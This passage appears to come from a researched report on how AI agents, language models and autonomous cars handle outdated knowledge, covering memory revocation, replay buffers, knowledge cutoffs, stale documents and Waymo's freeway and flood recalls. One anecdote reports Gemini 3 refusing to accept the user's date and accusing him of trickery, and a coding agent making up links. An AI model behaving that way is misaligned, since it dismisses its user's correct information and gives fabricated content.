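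A revoked memory goes into an archive, where the agent no longer uses it but can restore it if new evidence supports it. This would work well for a road that closes each winter, although the agent would have to collect new evidence every spring.

In the main experiment, an agent chose tools for a series of tasks, and the tool that worked changed without warning. After a complete reversal, an agent that kept every memory succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, one without memory in 30.9%, and one with TEPA in 95.0%. An agent that replaced old memories with new ones also succeeded in 21.0%, because it recorded only successful choices. Its remembered choices kept failing, so it rarely had a success to replace them with. An agent that records only the routes it completed could have the same problem when a road closes.

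The experiment mainly tested whether the memory was kept up to date. Simple programs made the choices, so it doesn't show how a language model would use the updated memory. Every observation also had a clear subject. On a separate benchmark that used a language model and stated each new fact outright, plain replacement and TEPA both scored 89.0%. The agent in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) uses replacement for object locations, so when a book moves from the bed to the desk, the desk becomes its stored location. TEPA's score fell to 4% on questions that required combining several facts. That is a serious limitation for route planning, where one closure can affect many stored routes and travel times.

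### Old experience in learned planning models

Some agents store their picture of the world in a neural network that they train as they act. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error, and trains a *world model* to predict the result and reward of each action. The agent can then plan by trying out actions in the model. If a road closes, such an agent should be able to find a new route without driving every alternative first.

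The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2020, checks whether agents can adapt when part of their environment changes. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a simplified version. An agent first explores an area with two goals, worth 4 and 2 points, and learns to prefer the first. The first goal's value then drops to 1, and the agent trains while confined to a zone around that goal. Finally, the experimenters test the agent from starting points all over the area. To choose correctly, it has to combine the first goal's new value with what it learned earlier about the second goal and how to reach it.

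MuZero, a well-known planning agent, failed the test in 2020, and PlaNet and Dreamer failed in 2022. The main cause for PlaNet and Dreamer was the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which the agent repeatedly trains its model. Training on old experience keeps the model from forgetting places the agent hasn't visited recently, but the buffer also contains the old reward. If a share $s$ of the stored visits to the first goal predates the change, a network that minimises squared error will predict the average reward:

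$$4s+1(1-s)=1+3s$$

This stays above the other goal's 2 points until $s$ falls below one third. In one of the experiments, a later version of Dreamer with a large buffer predicted about 2.5 instead of 1, so the outdated goal still looked better.

A small buffer drops the old reward sooner, but it also drops everything from outside the zone. With one, the same agent learned the new value correctly but forgot the other goal's value.

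Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved this by removing old experience only near the agent's current location. Before the main training, a network learns which situations are close together, measured by how few actions the agent needs to get from one to the other. When a new experience arrives and its neighbourhood in the buffer is full, the buffer drops the oldest experience in that neighbourhood. The outdated rewards around the first goal soon disappear, while experience from elsewhere remains. With this buffer, PlaNet and the later Dreamer came close to the best possible score after the change. In a simpler task, the buffer held about 30,000 experiences, compared with 4.5 million in an ordinary buffer.

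This work is from 2023 and covers only changes in reward. Two studies from 2026 used DreamerV3, a newer agent, to control a simulated walking robot whose body or surroundings changed. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) had the agent monitor its prediction errors and discard all but its newest 10,000 experiences when those errors rose suddenly. In the main comparisons, Yang triggered this step at the known moment of change. When gravity doubled, this agent's later score averaged 459, compared with 256 for one that kept all its experience. In a separate test, the detector registered the change within 200 to 1,000 simulation frames. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that discarded old experience levelled off at about 716, while the one that kept everything recovered to about 900.

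Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain this as a trade-off. Suppose the agent estimates some quantity from $n_o$ old and $n_f$ fresh measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the change has shifted the true value by $M$. The best weight for the old data is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{n_f}{n_o}+n_f\left(\dfrac{M}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

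An agent with 1,000 old measurements and 10 fresh ones should give the old data 99% of the weight if nothing has changed, 90% if the measured quantity has shifted by a tenth of the noise in one measurement, and 9% if it has shifted by as much as that noise. So a small change hardly justifies discarding old data, though discarding it makes more sense as fresh data accumulate.

The experiments also varied whether the change lasted. The third column of scores is for a buffer that keeps a broad mixture of past experience.

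| Change in motor strength | Keep all | Keep newest 10,000 | Keep a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| Alternates between full and half | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| None | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Dropping old experience helped when the change was permanent and hurt when the old conditions came back. The mixture did well in both cases but lost some performance when nothing changed. In all five runs with a permanent halving, the researchers' software detected the change one episode later, but it made the better choice about whether to drop the old data in only three. A map operator has the same difficulty when it's unclear whether a lane closure is permanent.

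Navigation can also involve changes in layout, which none of these three studies tested. *Before We Adapt* (2026) distinguishes such changes from changes in a world's rules, such as the effect of an action or the value of a reward. The replay studies altered rewards and physical conditions but not layout. A closed bridge would be a particular problem for local forgetting, because the method fixes its measure of nearness early in training. Two points on opposite banks would still count as neighbours after the closure, so new experience on one bank could replace valid experience from the other. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would have to keep relearning which places are close together.

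## Whether language models know that their knowledge has aged

In the experiments on agents' memories, the notes were stored outside the language model, so software could check and delete them. Facts that a model learned in training have no dates attached, so the model needs at least a rough estimate of a fact's age to weigh it against new evidence. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, but a single date describes the training data poorly.

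### Why a training snapshot has no single date

Suppose ten web pages a month mention a bridge for 20 years. The city then closes it, and six months later a developer collects training data. The data contain 2,400 pages from when the bridge was open and 60 from after it closed. A model that learns what most pages say will treat the bridge as open, even though its stated cutoff is six months after the closure. If the bridge is famous, a burst of news coverage might outweigh the older pages, but the closure of a side street would get no such coverage.

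*Dated Data* (2024) introduced the *effective cutoff*, which can differ for each source of text in the training data. The method tests how well a model predicts versions of the same documents from different dates, and the effective cutoff is the date of the versions it predicts best. This date often differed from the stated cutoff, for two reasons. New releases of CommonCrawl, a web archive that most developers use, contain a lot of much older text. Software for removing duplicates also misses many near-copies, some of them out of date.

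*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured models' cutoffs using only their answers to 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. The questions, about seven for each week, were chosen to be hard to answer before the events happened. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method located the dates at which the tested model's average score dropped.

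| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 before the first drop, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs like this may come from separate phases of training. But at least 11 models from nine developers have a drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a training phase then. A change in the questions, or in web data that the developers share, seems a better explanation.

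The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was about three months before the stated date on the news questions. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on American economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions fell to chance after mid-2021, two and a half years before the stated date. Nobody seems to have measured the effective cutoff for streets or buildings, but most of them get far less coverage than share prices or national news.

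### Whether a model knows what year it is

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025," he wrote on X, as quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024 and it initially had no internet connection. Its replies accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only once it could look things up online.

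A model has some reason to doubt a user's word, but Gemini's starting assumption about the date was poor. GPT-4o came out about ten months after its measured cutoff, and Claude Sonnet 4 about five. If people use a model evenly over the year after its release, the average question arrives 11 to 16 months after the cutoff. A model with no other information should therefore assume that about a year has passed since its cutoff. The problem continued after Gemini 3's release. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a coding agent that made up links and then explained why it believed 2026 was in the future.

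Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, asked models for the year. They also gave them the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future one. The first year for which the past tense is less likely is the year the model implicitly treats as the present. Across 13 models not yet trained as assistants, this year differed from the real cutoff by an average of ten months.

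The researchers then told a small model, OLMo 2 1B, that the current year was a different year between 1900 and 2250. After training with such instructions, it stated the new year correctly for 94.6% of the 351 target years, but its verb tenses shifted to match for only 1.7%. Among the newer models, Qwen3.5-27B had the best result for verb tense, at 53.3%, and stated the year correctly every time.

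These figures probably overstate the practical problem, because most of the target years were far from the present. When the researchers told OLMo that the year was 2029, its verb tenses matched that year, but when they told it 2041, its tenses implied 2024. A navigation system needs its model's assumed date moved forward by only a year or two, so the 2029 result is more relevant, though it is a single case.

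Telling a model to act as if it were an earlier date can also change what it claims to know without changing its answers much. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to predict economic figures as if on a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told Llama 3.3 70B to act as if its knowledge ended before a given historical event. It still treated 28% of the events as having happened, though it had correctly dated all of them beforehand. Having it first restate its cutoff and recall relevant dated facts reduced this to about 10%.

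### Whether it can tell which facts have changed

Even with the correct date, a model can't recall a change that happened after its training. At most it can have indirect evidence that something has changed, such as the fact that football clubs often replace their coaches.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked inside six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters for evidence that they know their knowledge has aged. They wrote 3,511 questions about who governed, coached, chaired or owned something in a given year. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to pick out the facts that had changed since the model's cutoff. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Methods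 based on the model's confidence, or on signals of whether its answer is true, averaged at most 0.57.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its knowledge is outdated, because it recalls an outdated name much as it recalls a current one. In one test, a filter that flagged low-confidence answers let through 55% of the outdated names. About 31% of these names came with more confidence than the typical correct answer.

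To check that the probe was not just picking out certain kinds of question, the researchers gave identical questions to two models, one trained before a change and one after it. The probe gave the older model the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. This figure may be too high, because the probes had probably trained on some of the facts used in the comparisons. The largest comparison used 985 questions, but the researchers had set aside only about a fifth of the facts for testing.

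The models do not seem to use the signal. Removing it from Llama 2 changed none of 300 answers. Amplifying it made the outdated name less likely relative to the current one, but similar shifts occurred for answers that were not outdated. The researchers conclude that the signal reflects competition between several names learned in training. That makes it less promising for physical places. A new mayor's name may already appear in the training data as a candidate or deputy, but a closed bridge has no successor, so there may be no competing name to detect. A shop that replaced another is closer to the mayor's case.

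Qian and colleagues compared models' accuracy on 2,226 dated facts with their stated confidence. For each fact, the model first chose among possible values. In a separate question, it chose a value together with a statement that it knew the answer or was guessing. The accuracy figures in the first column exclude facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would score about 27%.

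| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

GPT-5 claimed to know less than it did, but it stopped claiming knowledge in the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter its accuracy dropped. It disclaimed knowledge of nearly all later facts. Llama kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. If a model looks up whatever it claims not to know, GPT-5's kind of error causes some unnecessary searches, while Llama's leads to wrong answers that nobody checks.

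Facts about a particular time, such as the inflation rate in June 2023, never go out of date, unlike facts about streets. A model could therefore identify exactly when its knowledge ends and still describe a closed bridge as open because it was open then.

### Outdated medical advice

In medicine, acting on an old answer could do serious harm. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected successive versions of clinical guidelines and found 721 differences between an old version and the latest one. They turned each difference into a multiple-choice question in a test called TempoMed-Bench. The options were the current advice, the old advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

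GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the old advice 15.1%. Llama 3.2 3B chose the old advice 27.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 7.6% of the time, mainly because it chose "I don't know" 36.7% of the time. The test did not involve any patients, so it measures how often a model would repeat withdrawn advice but not how much harm would follow.

The models' accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that other texts have had less time to cite the newer advice, just as few pages mention a recently closed bridge. The models were also bad at dating changes. When asked about the advice for every year from 2000 to 2026, GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right point in only 3.6% of cases.

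They then gave two models search tools through the systems ToolUniverse and Biomni. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the current guideline and the earlier one.

| Model | Tools | Current guideline | Earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7 | 37.7 |
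| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

With 721 questions, differences of one to three points could be chance, so for current guidelines only GPT-5's gain with ToolUniverse is clear. In one failure the researchers examined, the search had found the right guideline along with other documents that conflicted with it. A search about a road can easily return conflicting documents too, since an old route description and last week's closure notice may both match the query.

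### When a document contradicts the model's memory

The first experiments on such conflicts seemed to give inconsistent results, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in a passage with a different one, and models still gave the answer they remembered 47% of the time. In 2022, Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages at once, and models did so less than 3.6% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent, coherent passages that contradicted the model's memory, and models followed the passages 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the differences to both the quality and the amount of evidence.

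Later work found that models can also rely too much on documents. In *Task Matters* (2025), a contradictory document lowered performance on every type of task that required knowledge. When the model was supposed to ignore the document and answer from memory, a plausible document hurt performance more than an implausible one. *Three Regimes* cites a result in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on such questions fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the document was highly plausible. Models also have no simple internal switch between memory and documents. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research in which parts of a network that favoured memory began to favour the document, or the reverse, after a slight change in how much the two sources conflicted.

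Much of this research used altered or invented documents, but *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) used information that had once been correct. It covered 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform policy had changed, and measured how often an outdated document made a model abandon a correct answer. A Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%, rising to 66% and 75% when the models were told to trust the document. The models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials. An outdated document also made GPT-5.5, a newer model, abandon 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right without the document.

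Following the document can still be the better policy. Suppose a share $s$ of the documents is outdated and the rest are right, and the model's memory is right with probability $a$. Always following the document gives the right answer with probability $1-s$, so it beats relying on memory when

$$s < 1-a$$

Without documents, Claude Opus 4.5 was right about recent medical changes 87% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 7B was right 61% of the time. Claude should therefore defer to a collection of documents only if less than 13% of them are outdated, while Qwen should defer if less than 39% are, so keeping outdated documents out is more important for models that are more accurate without them.

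A model should follow a document only while it is valid. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with "today" dated either before or after the guidance changed. The date alone made little difference. When the researchers also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

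An entry such as "lane closed until 14 March" should therefore be much more useful to a large model than "lane closed, recorded 3 March". If an entry has no end date, software can rank newer documents higher. In the same study, a ranking that used dates and signs that a document had been replaced reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

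### Places that have changed

The best evidence about places comes from Vietnam. On 1 July 2025 the country reduced its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321, so every postal address changed. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew about the reform. When asked about an old address without a date, 14 of those 20 named the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. Adding a date to the question raised this share to as much as 100%. Most of the models that knew about the reform therefore did not use that knowledge by default.

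Where the date appeared also mattered. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without step-by-step reasoning, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When the date was in the question and the models could reason first, seven of eight never gave only the old province. Someone who types an old-style address today has probably copied it from an old document and wants to get there now, though the address may also suggest that the question is about the past.

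Knowing about the reform may also help a model choose between conflicting documents. When given passages from both before and after the reform, small models that did not know about it gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of the questions, compared with 0% to 5% for five models that knew about it. The two groups also differed in size or developer, so knowledge of the reform may not explain the whole gap.

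Businesses move and close more often than provincial borders change. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) tested models' information about city venues. The hallucination rate fell only from 35.2% for GPT-4o mini to 24.3% for the much newer GPT-6 Luna, and adding web search lowered it significantly in just two of five cities. The rate doesn't distinguish a café that closed last year from one that never existed, though only the first error comes from outdated knowledge. *TransitLM* (2026) describes a model that plans public transport routes in four Chinese cities entirely from its weights. Its developers have to retrain it whenever the transport network changes, and they also have to add new stations to its vocabulary.

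None of these studies tested closed roads or altered buildings, which an agent can often check by looking again. A model can't observe who chairs a company or whether a treatment still has official approval, so it depends on documents for those facts. A robot in front of a bricked-up doorway doesn't need its model's training cutoff date, as long as it interprets the camera image correctly and acts on it, which some of the models on the ice grid failed to do. The age of the model's knowledge matters more in planning, before the agent can see the place. The only nearby bridge is worth looking up before setting out, because a wrong memory of it could add an hour to the trip, while a wrong memory of a café adds only a short walk.

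One observation can also be evidence about many other places. A single new-style address sign in Ho Chi Minh City implies that every old address in the country is out of date. Estimating a rate of change street by street would miss this, because it assumes that each change is independent. The model would still have to apply the inference to addresses it hasn't seen, and most of the models that knew about the reform failed to do so when the question gave no date.

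## What real navigation failures show

Real failures are harder to interpret than experiments. To blame an outdated map, an investigator has to know what the map showed, what the sensors or the driver could have picked up, and whether the system acted on the map or on that other information. Public accounts rarely cover all of this. The table sorts five cases by these three points, and "not stated" means the official account omits the point.

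| Case | Stored picture | What could be perceived | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis in closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Not stated | Closure signs and cones | Missed hazard |
| Waymo robotaxi on a flooded road, 2026 | Not stated | The water, which the car detected | Missed hazard |
| Driver at a collapsed bridge, 2022 | A usable bridge, according to a lawsuit | Very little, at night and without barriers | Missed hazard |
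| Waymo robotaxi at a junction with police, 2026 | An officer's directions, given moments earlier | No officer, because something blocked the view | Missed hazard |
| Tesla at a freeway exit, 2018 | Not stated | Lane markings | Missed hazard |

### Waymo's cars on closed freeways

Waymo extended its service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April the same thing happened five more times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working.

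Waymo lists these 13 entries in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted in June to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). The car may therefore have detected that something was wrong, but a passenger's impression can't establish what.

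Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Two days later, it announced that it had suspended freeway trips in all four cities where it offered them (Carrier Management, 2026). On 8 June, its safety board decided to recall all 3,871 driving systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where the cars may go.

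Waymo described the remedy in an amended report to NHTSA on 2 July. New software recognises construction zones better, prioritises them more appropriately over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies pre-planned zones and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that enters one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

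Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars drove into closed lanes eight more times, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November alone, three entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in a rolling roadblock. Waymo updated its software that day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but on 9 November three more drove into lanes that crews had coned off, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

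On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The department told Paoletto (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026) that the hazard remained despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

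The ban applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no date. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles and, unlike the June recall, includes the sixth-generation driving system. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company was still working on the remedy and said that nobody had reported a collision or injury in these events.

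There were 13 reported entries in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November, so the June remedy evidently did not solve the problem. It may still have helped, because the fleet's freeway mileage probably differed between the two periods, and Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the first. These accounts also omit the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

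In a similar case, NHTSA is investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of these incidents happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix.

### Whether an outdated map was to blame

The June report attributes the entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It does not list an outdated map as a cause. The separate field for the cause is blank in both the original and the amended report. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) likewise describes software that may let a car enter a closed zone. California's statement describes what the cars did but gives no technical explanation.

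Waymo calls the Phoenix construction zones "pre-planned", which suggests that better stored information could have helped. Somebody knew about the closures before the cars arrived, and a work-zone feed might have put them on the map. Part of the remedy was to identify such zones better, but this doesn't establish that the map lacked the closures in April. Waymo would need more complete data if the closures were missing, or software that acts on its existing data if they were there but didn't change the route.

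The two official reasons also require different repairs. Software that failed to recognise cones and signs needs better perception, but more accurate cameras would not help if the software recognised them and gave another hazard priority. The report does not divide the 13 entries between the two reasons, although for the six in Phoenix it mentions only a failure to recognise the closure signs.

Wrong priorities are a particular problem for the cautious rule, which gives no clear answer when every option carries a risk. A car avoiding a hazard in its own lane may move into a coned-off lane where people are working, since that lane can easily seem safer if it looks empty.

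The case also weakens Lambert and Hays's proposal that vehicles should leave cones and temporary closures to object recognition, since seven cars drove between cones. The proposal might still work with better software, but a company that relies on recognition alone has no backup when it fails. Putting scheduled closures on the map would provide one.

All 13 entries happened on only three dates, which is equally consistent with an error in a shared map and with a weakness in the software that every car runs.

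The dates suggest a limit on fleet reporting, because a car that doesn't recognise a closure can't report it. If several of the cars entered the same zone, the first gave the others no warning. An operator could instead look for indirect signs, such as a car that suddenly has cones on both sides or a remote worker taking over. Waymo's plan to involve remote staff more often may help with this.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

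The flood recall shows more clearly what went wrong. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that another Waymo car was stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

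In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. The sensors had detected the water, so a more accurate map or better detection would not have been enough without a change in how the car responded. The Next Web attributes the failure to the lack of a rule that made the car stop for water in its path, but the recall report does not include that explanation.

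Slowing down is a good response to uncertainty only if it reduces the harm or gives the car time to learn more. Driving into deep water slowly does almost as much harm as driving in fast, so a car should stop for possible deep water at a lower probability of danger than it would for most hazards. It can still slow down as it approaches, but it should stop at the edge unless it has good evidence that the road is passable.

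Waymo's first remedy relied on stored information. From 20 April, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA confirms in its letter that all the affected vehicles received this interim update that day. The update did not prevent another flooding incident in Atlanta, where Waymo suspended its service in May.

A company that changes its map in this way deliberately accepts false hazards. If the map excludes a road whenever heavy rain is likely, it will exclude that road on many days when it doesn't flood. These unnecessary exclusions may be reasonable while the company develops a better response, but they will not appear in any accident record.

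### Drivers who followed their navigation apps

The clearest case of a stale map involves a human driver. On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was on his way home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, when he drove off the edge of a bridge that had collapsed in 2013. He died in the creek below. In September 2023, his family sued Google and the companies they said were responsible for the land and the bridge.

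According to the complaint, Google Maps directed Paxson over the bridge, although local people had told Google about the collapse. One resident reported it in 2020 through the app's "suggest an edit" feature, and Google replied by email that it was reviewing the suggestion. These are the family's allegations, not court findings. If they are correct, the map had been wrong for about nine years, and Google had the information needed to correct it for the last two. State troopers said there were no barriers or warning signs at the bridge, so a driver on a dark, unfamiliar road had little chance of noticing the error.

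Updating a map every hour doesn't help if a correct report sits unprocessed. Under the cautious rule, the app would have routed drivers around the bridge even if the report seemed unlikely, because a detour is a minor inconvenience compared with the danger of crossing. The company would need protection against pranksters, who could otherwise close a street with one false message, but it could still show drivers a warning while it checked the report.

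Location data from phones might have revealed the collapse without any report. If phones normally cross a bridge $\lambda$ times a day, independently of one another, the chance of no crossings in $t$ days is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

With one crossing a day on average, a week without any would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time. With one a month, it would take about three months without a crossing for that chance to fall below 5%. The method also requires a reliable count from before the collapse, which the company may not have for a quiet lane in 2013.

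Other accidents of this kind have less to do with change. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), Allen Lin, Kate Kuehl and colleagues collected detailed news reports of 158 catastrophic incidents in which people had been using personal navigation technology, and coded each report for what happened and what part the technology played. Missing data about road characteristics contributed to more than 24% of the incidents. Their recommendations also address routes over land that people are not allowed to use, routes planned without considering the weather, and unclear spoken or visual instructions at complicated junctions.

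If a map has never recorded whether a road is paved, a driver may assume the road is ordinary. The map is incomplete rather than outdated, so faster updates wouldn't help unless someone also began recording the surface. The 24% is a share of incidents serious or strange enough for a journalist to describe in detail, so we can't use it to estimate how often missing road data mislead drivers in general.

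In all these cases, a person could look through the windscreen, so having a human watch the road doesn't guarantee that they will correct the map's errors. Some drivers could have stopped but trusted the device, while others, like Paxson, probably could see nothing that would make them doubt it.

### The Minab school strike

During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, whose Maven software the US military used for targeting, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

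If the press reports are right, a stored record about the building was out of date. But the reports do not establish how much of the error came from software and how much from the people who supplied, checked or approved the target. An outdated record could also have misled a team without any AI. The strike is therefore weak evidence about how an AI system should choose between its memory and its sensors, though it shows how much harm an unchecked record can do.

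### When the stored picture was right

None of the official accounts described here identifies a car whose sensors wrongly overrode a correct map. The closest case is Waymo's other recall of 19 November, which concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

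Most likely, the officer had told the car to stop, and the car moved off once it could no longer detect the officer. If so, its memory was a better guide than its current view, because an instruction to stop still applies while a lorry passes between the officer and the camera. That memory was only seconds old and was not a map, but a rule that always favours current perception would cause the same failure. Waymo completed a software update for the problem on 6 November.

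A 2018 crash shows how perception can fail where a good map would have helped. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a barrier at a freeway exit in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, concluded in 2020 that Autopilot's limitations had led it to steer the car into the triangle of road between the main lanes and the exit. The board also blamed the driver's failure to respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot.

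An accurate lane map would have shown that the triangle was not a lane. The board did not mention a map when it stated the cause, so the crash is evidence of what cameras can get wrong, not of a car rejecting correct stored information.

In some cases of phantom braking, the car's perception probably overrode a map that correctly showed a clear motorway. Drivers who complain can describe the sudden braking, but they usually don't know what the car's map contained or how much weight the software gave it.

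### Which failures get recorded

The table is not evidence that missed hazards are more common than false ones, because missed hazards are more likely to be reported. When a car drives into a flood or a construction zone, police may respond, passengers may film it, and a federal recall may follow. Nobody reports a car that slows down for a harmless patch of tar and arrives a few seconds late. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but unnecessary caution seldom ends in a crash.

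The alarm example shows how badly this can distort the record. In a million tiles, its detector missed about three real changes and raised about 10,000 false alarms. Suppose that every missed change is dangerous and that the car slows down at every alarm. If half of the missed changes but only one in 10,000 of the false alarms became public, the record would contain one or two missed changes and one false alarm. A reader would think the two were about equally common, when false alarms were more than 3,000 times as frequent.

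False hazards become visible when many happen at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. Waymo's current freeway pause is another visible example, because it keeps the cars off open lanes as well as closed ones. Trips take longer, and the cars have to use ordinary streets, with their junctions and pedestrians. Any crash there would probably be recorded as a street crash, with no mention that the car would otherwise have taken the freeway.

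Databases of AI incidents have the same bias. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* (2026) is a public record of the first 13 freeway entries, based on seven press reports. Its editors created it on 19 June, two days after the date on Waymo's recall report and 69 days after the first freeway entry in Phoenix. They count all 13 events as one incident. The database has 14 press reports for the Mountain View crash, in which one person died. Counts of incidents or articles therefore depend heavily on how editors group events and how much the press covers them, which makes them a poor measure of how often systems fail.

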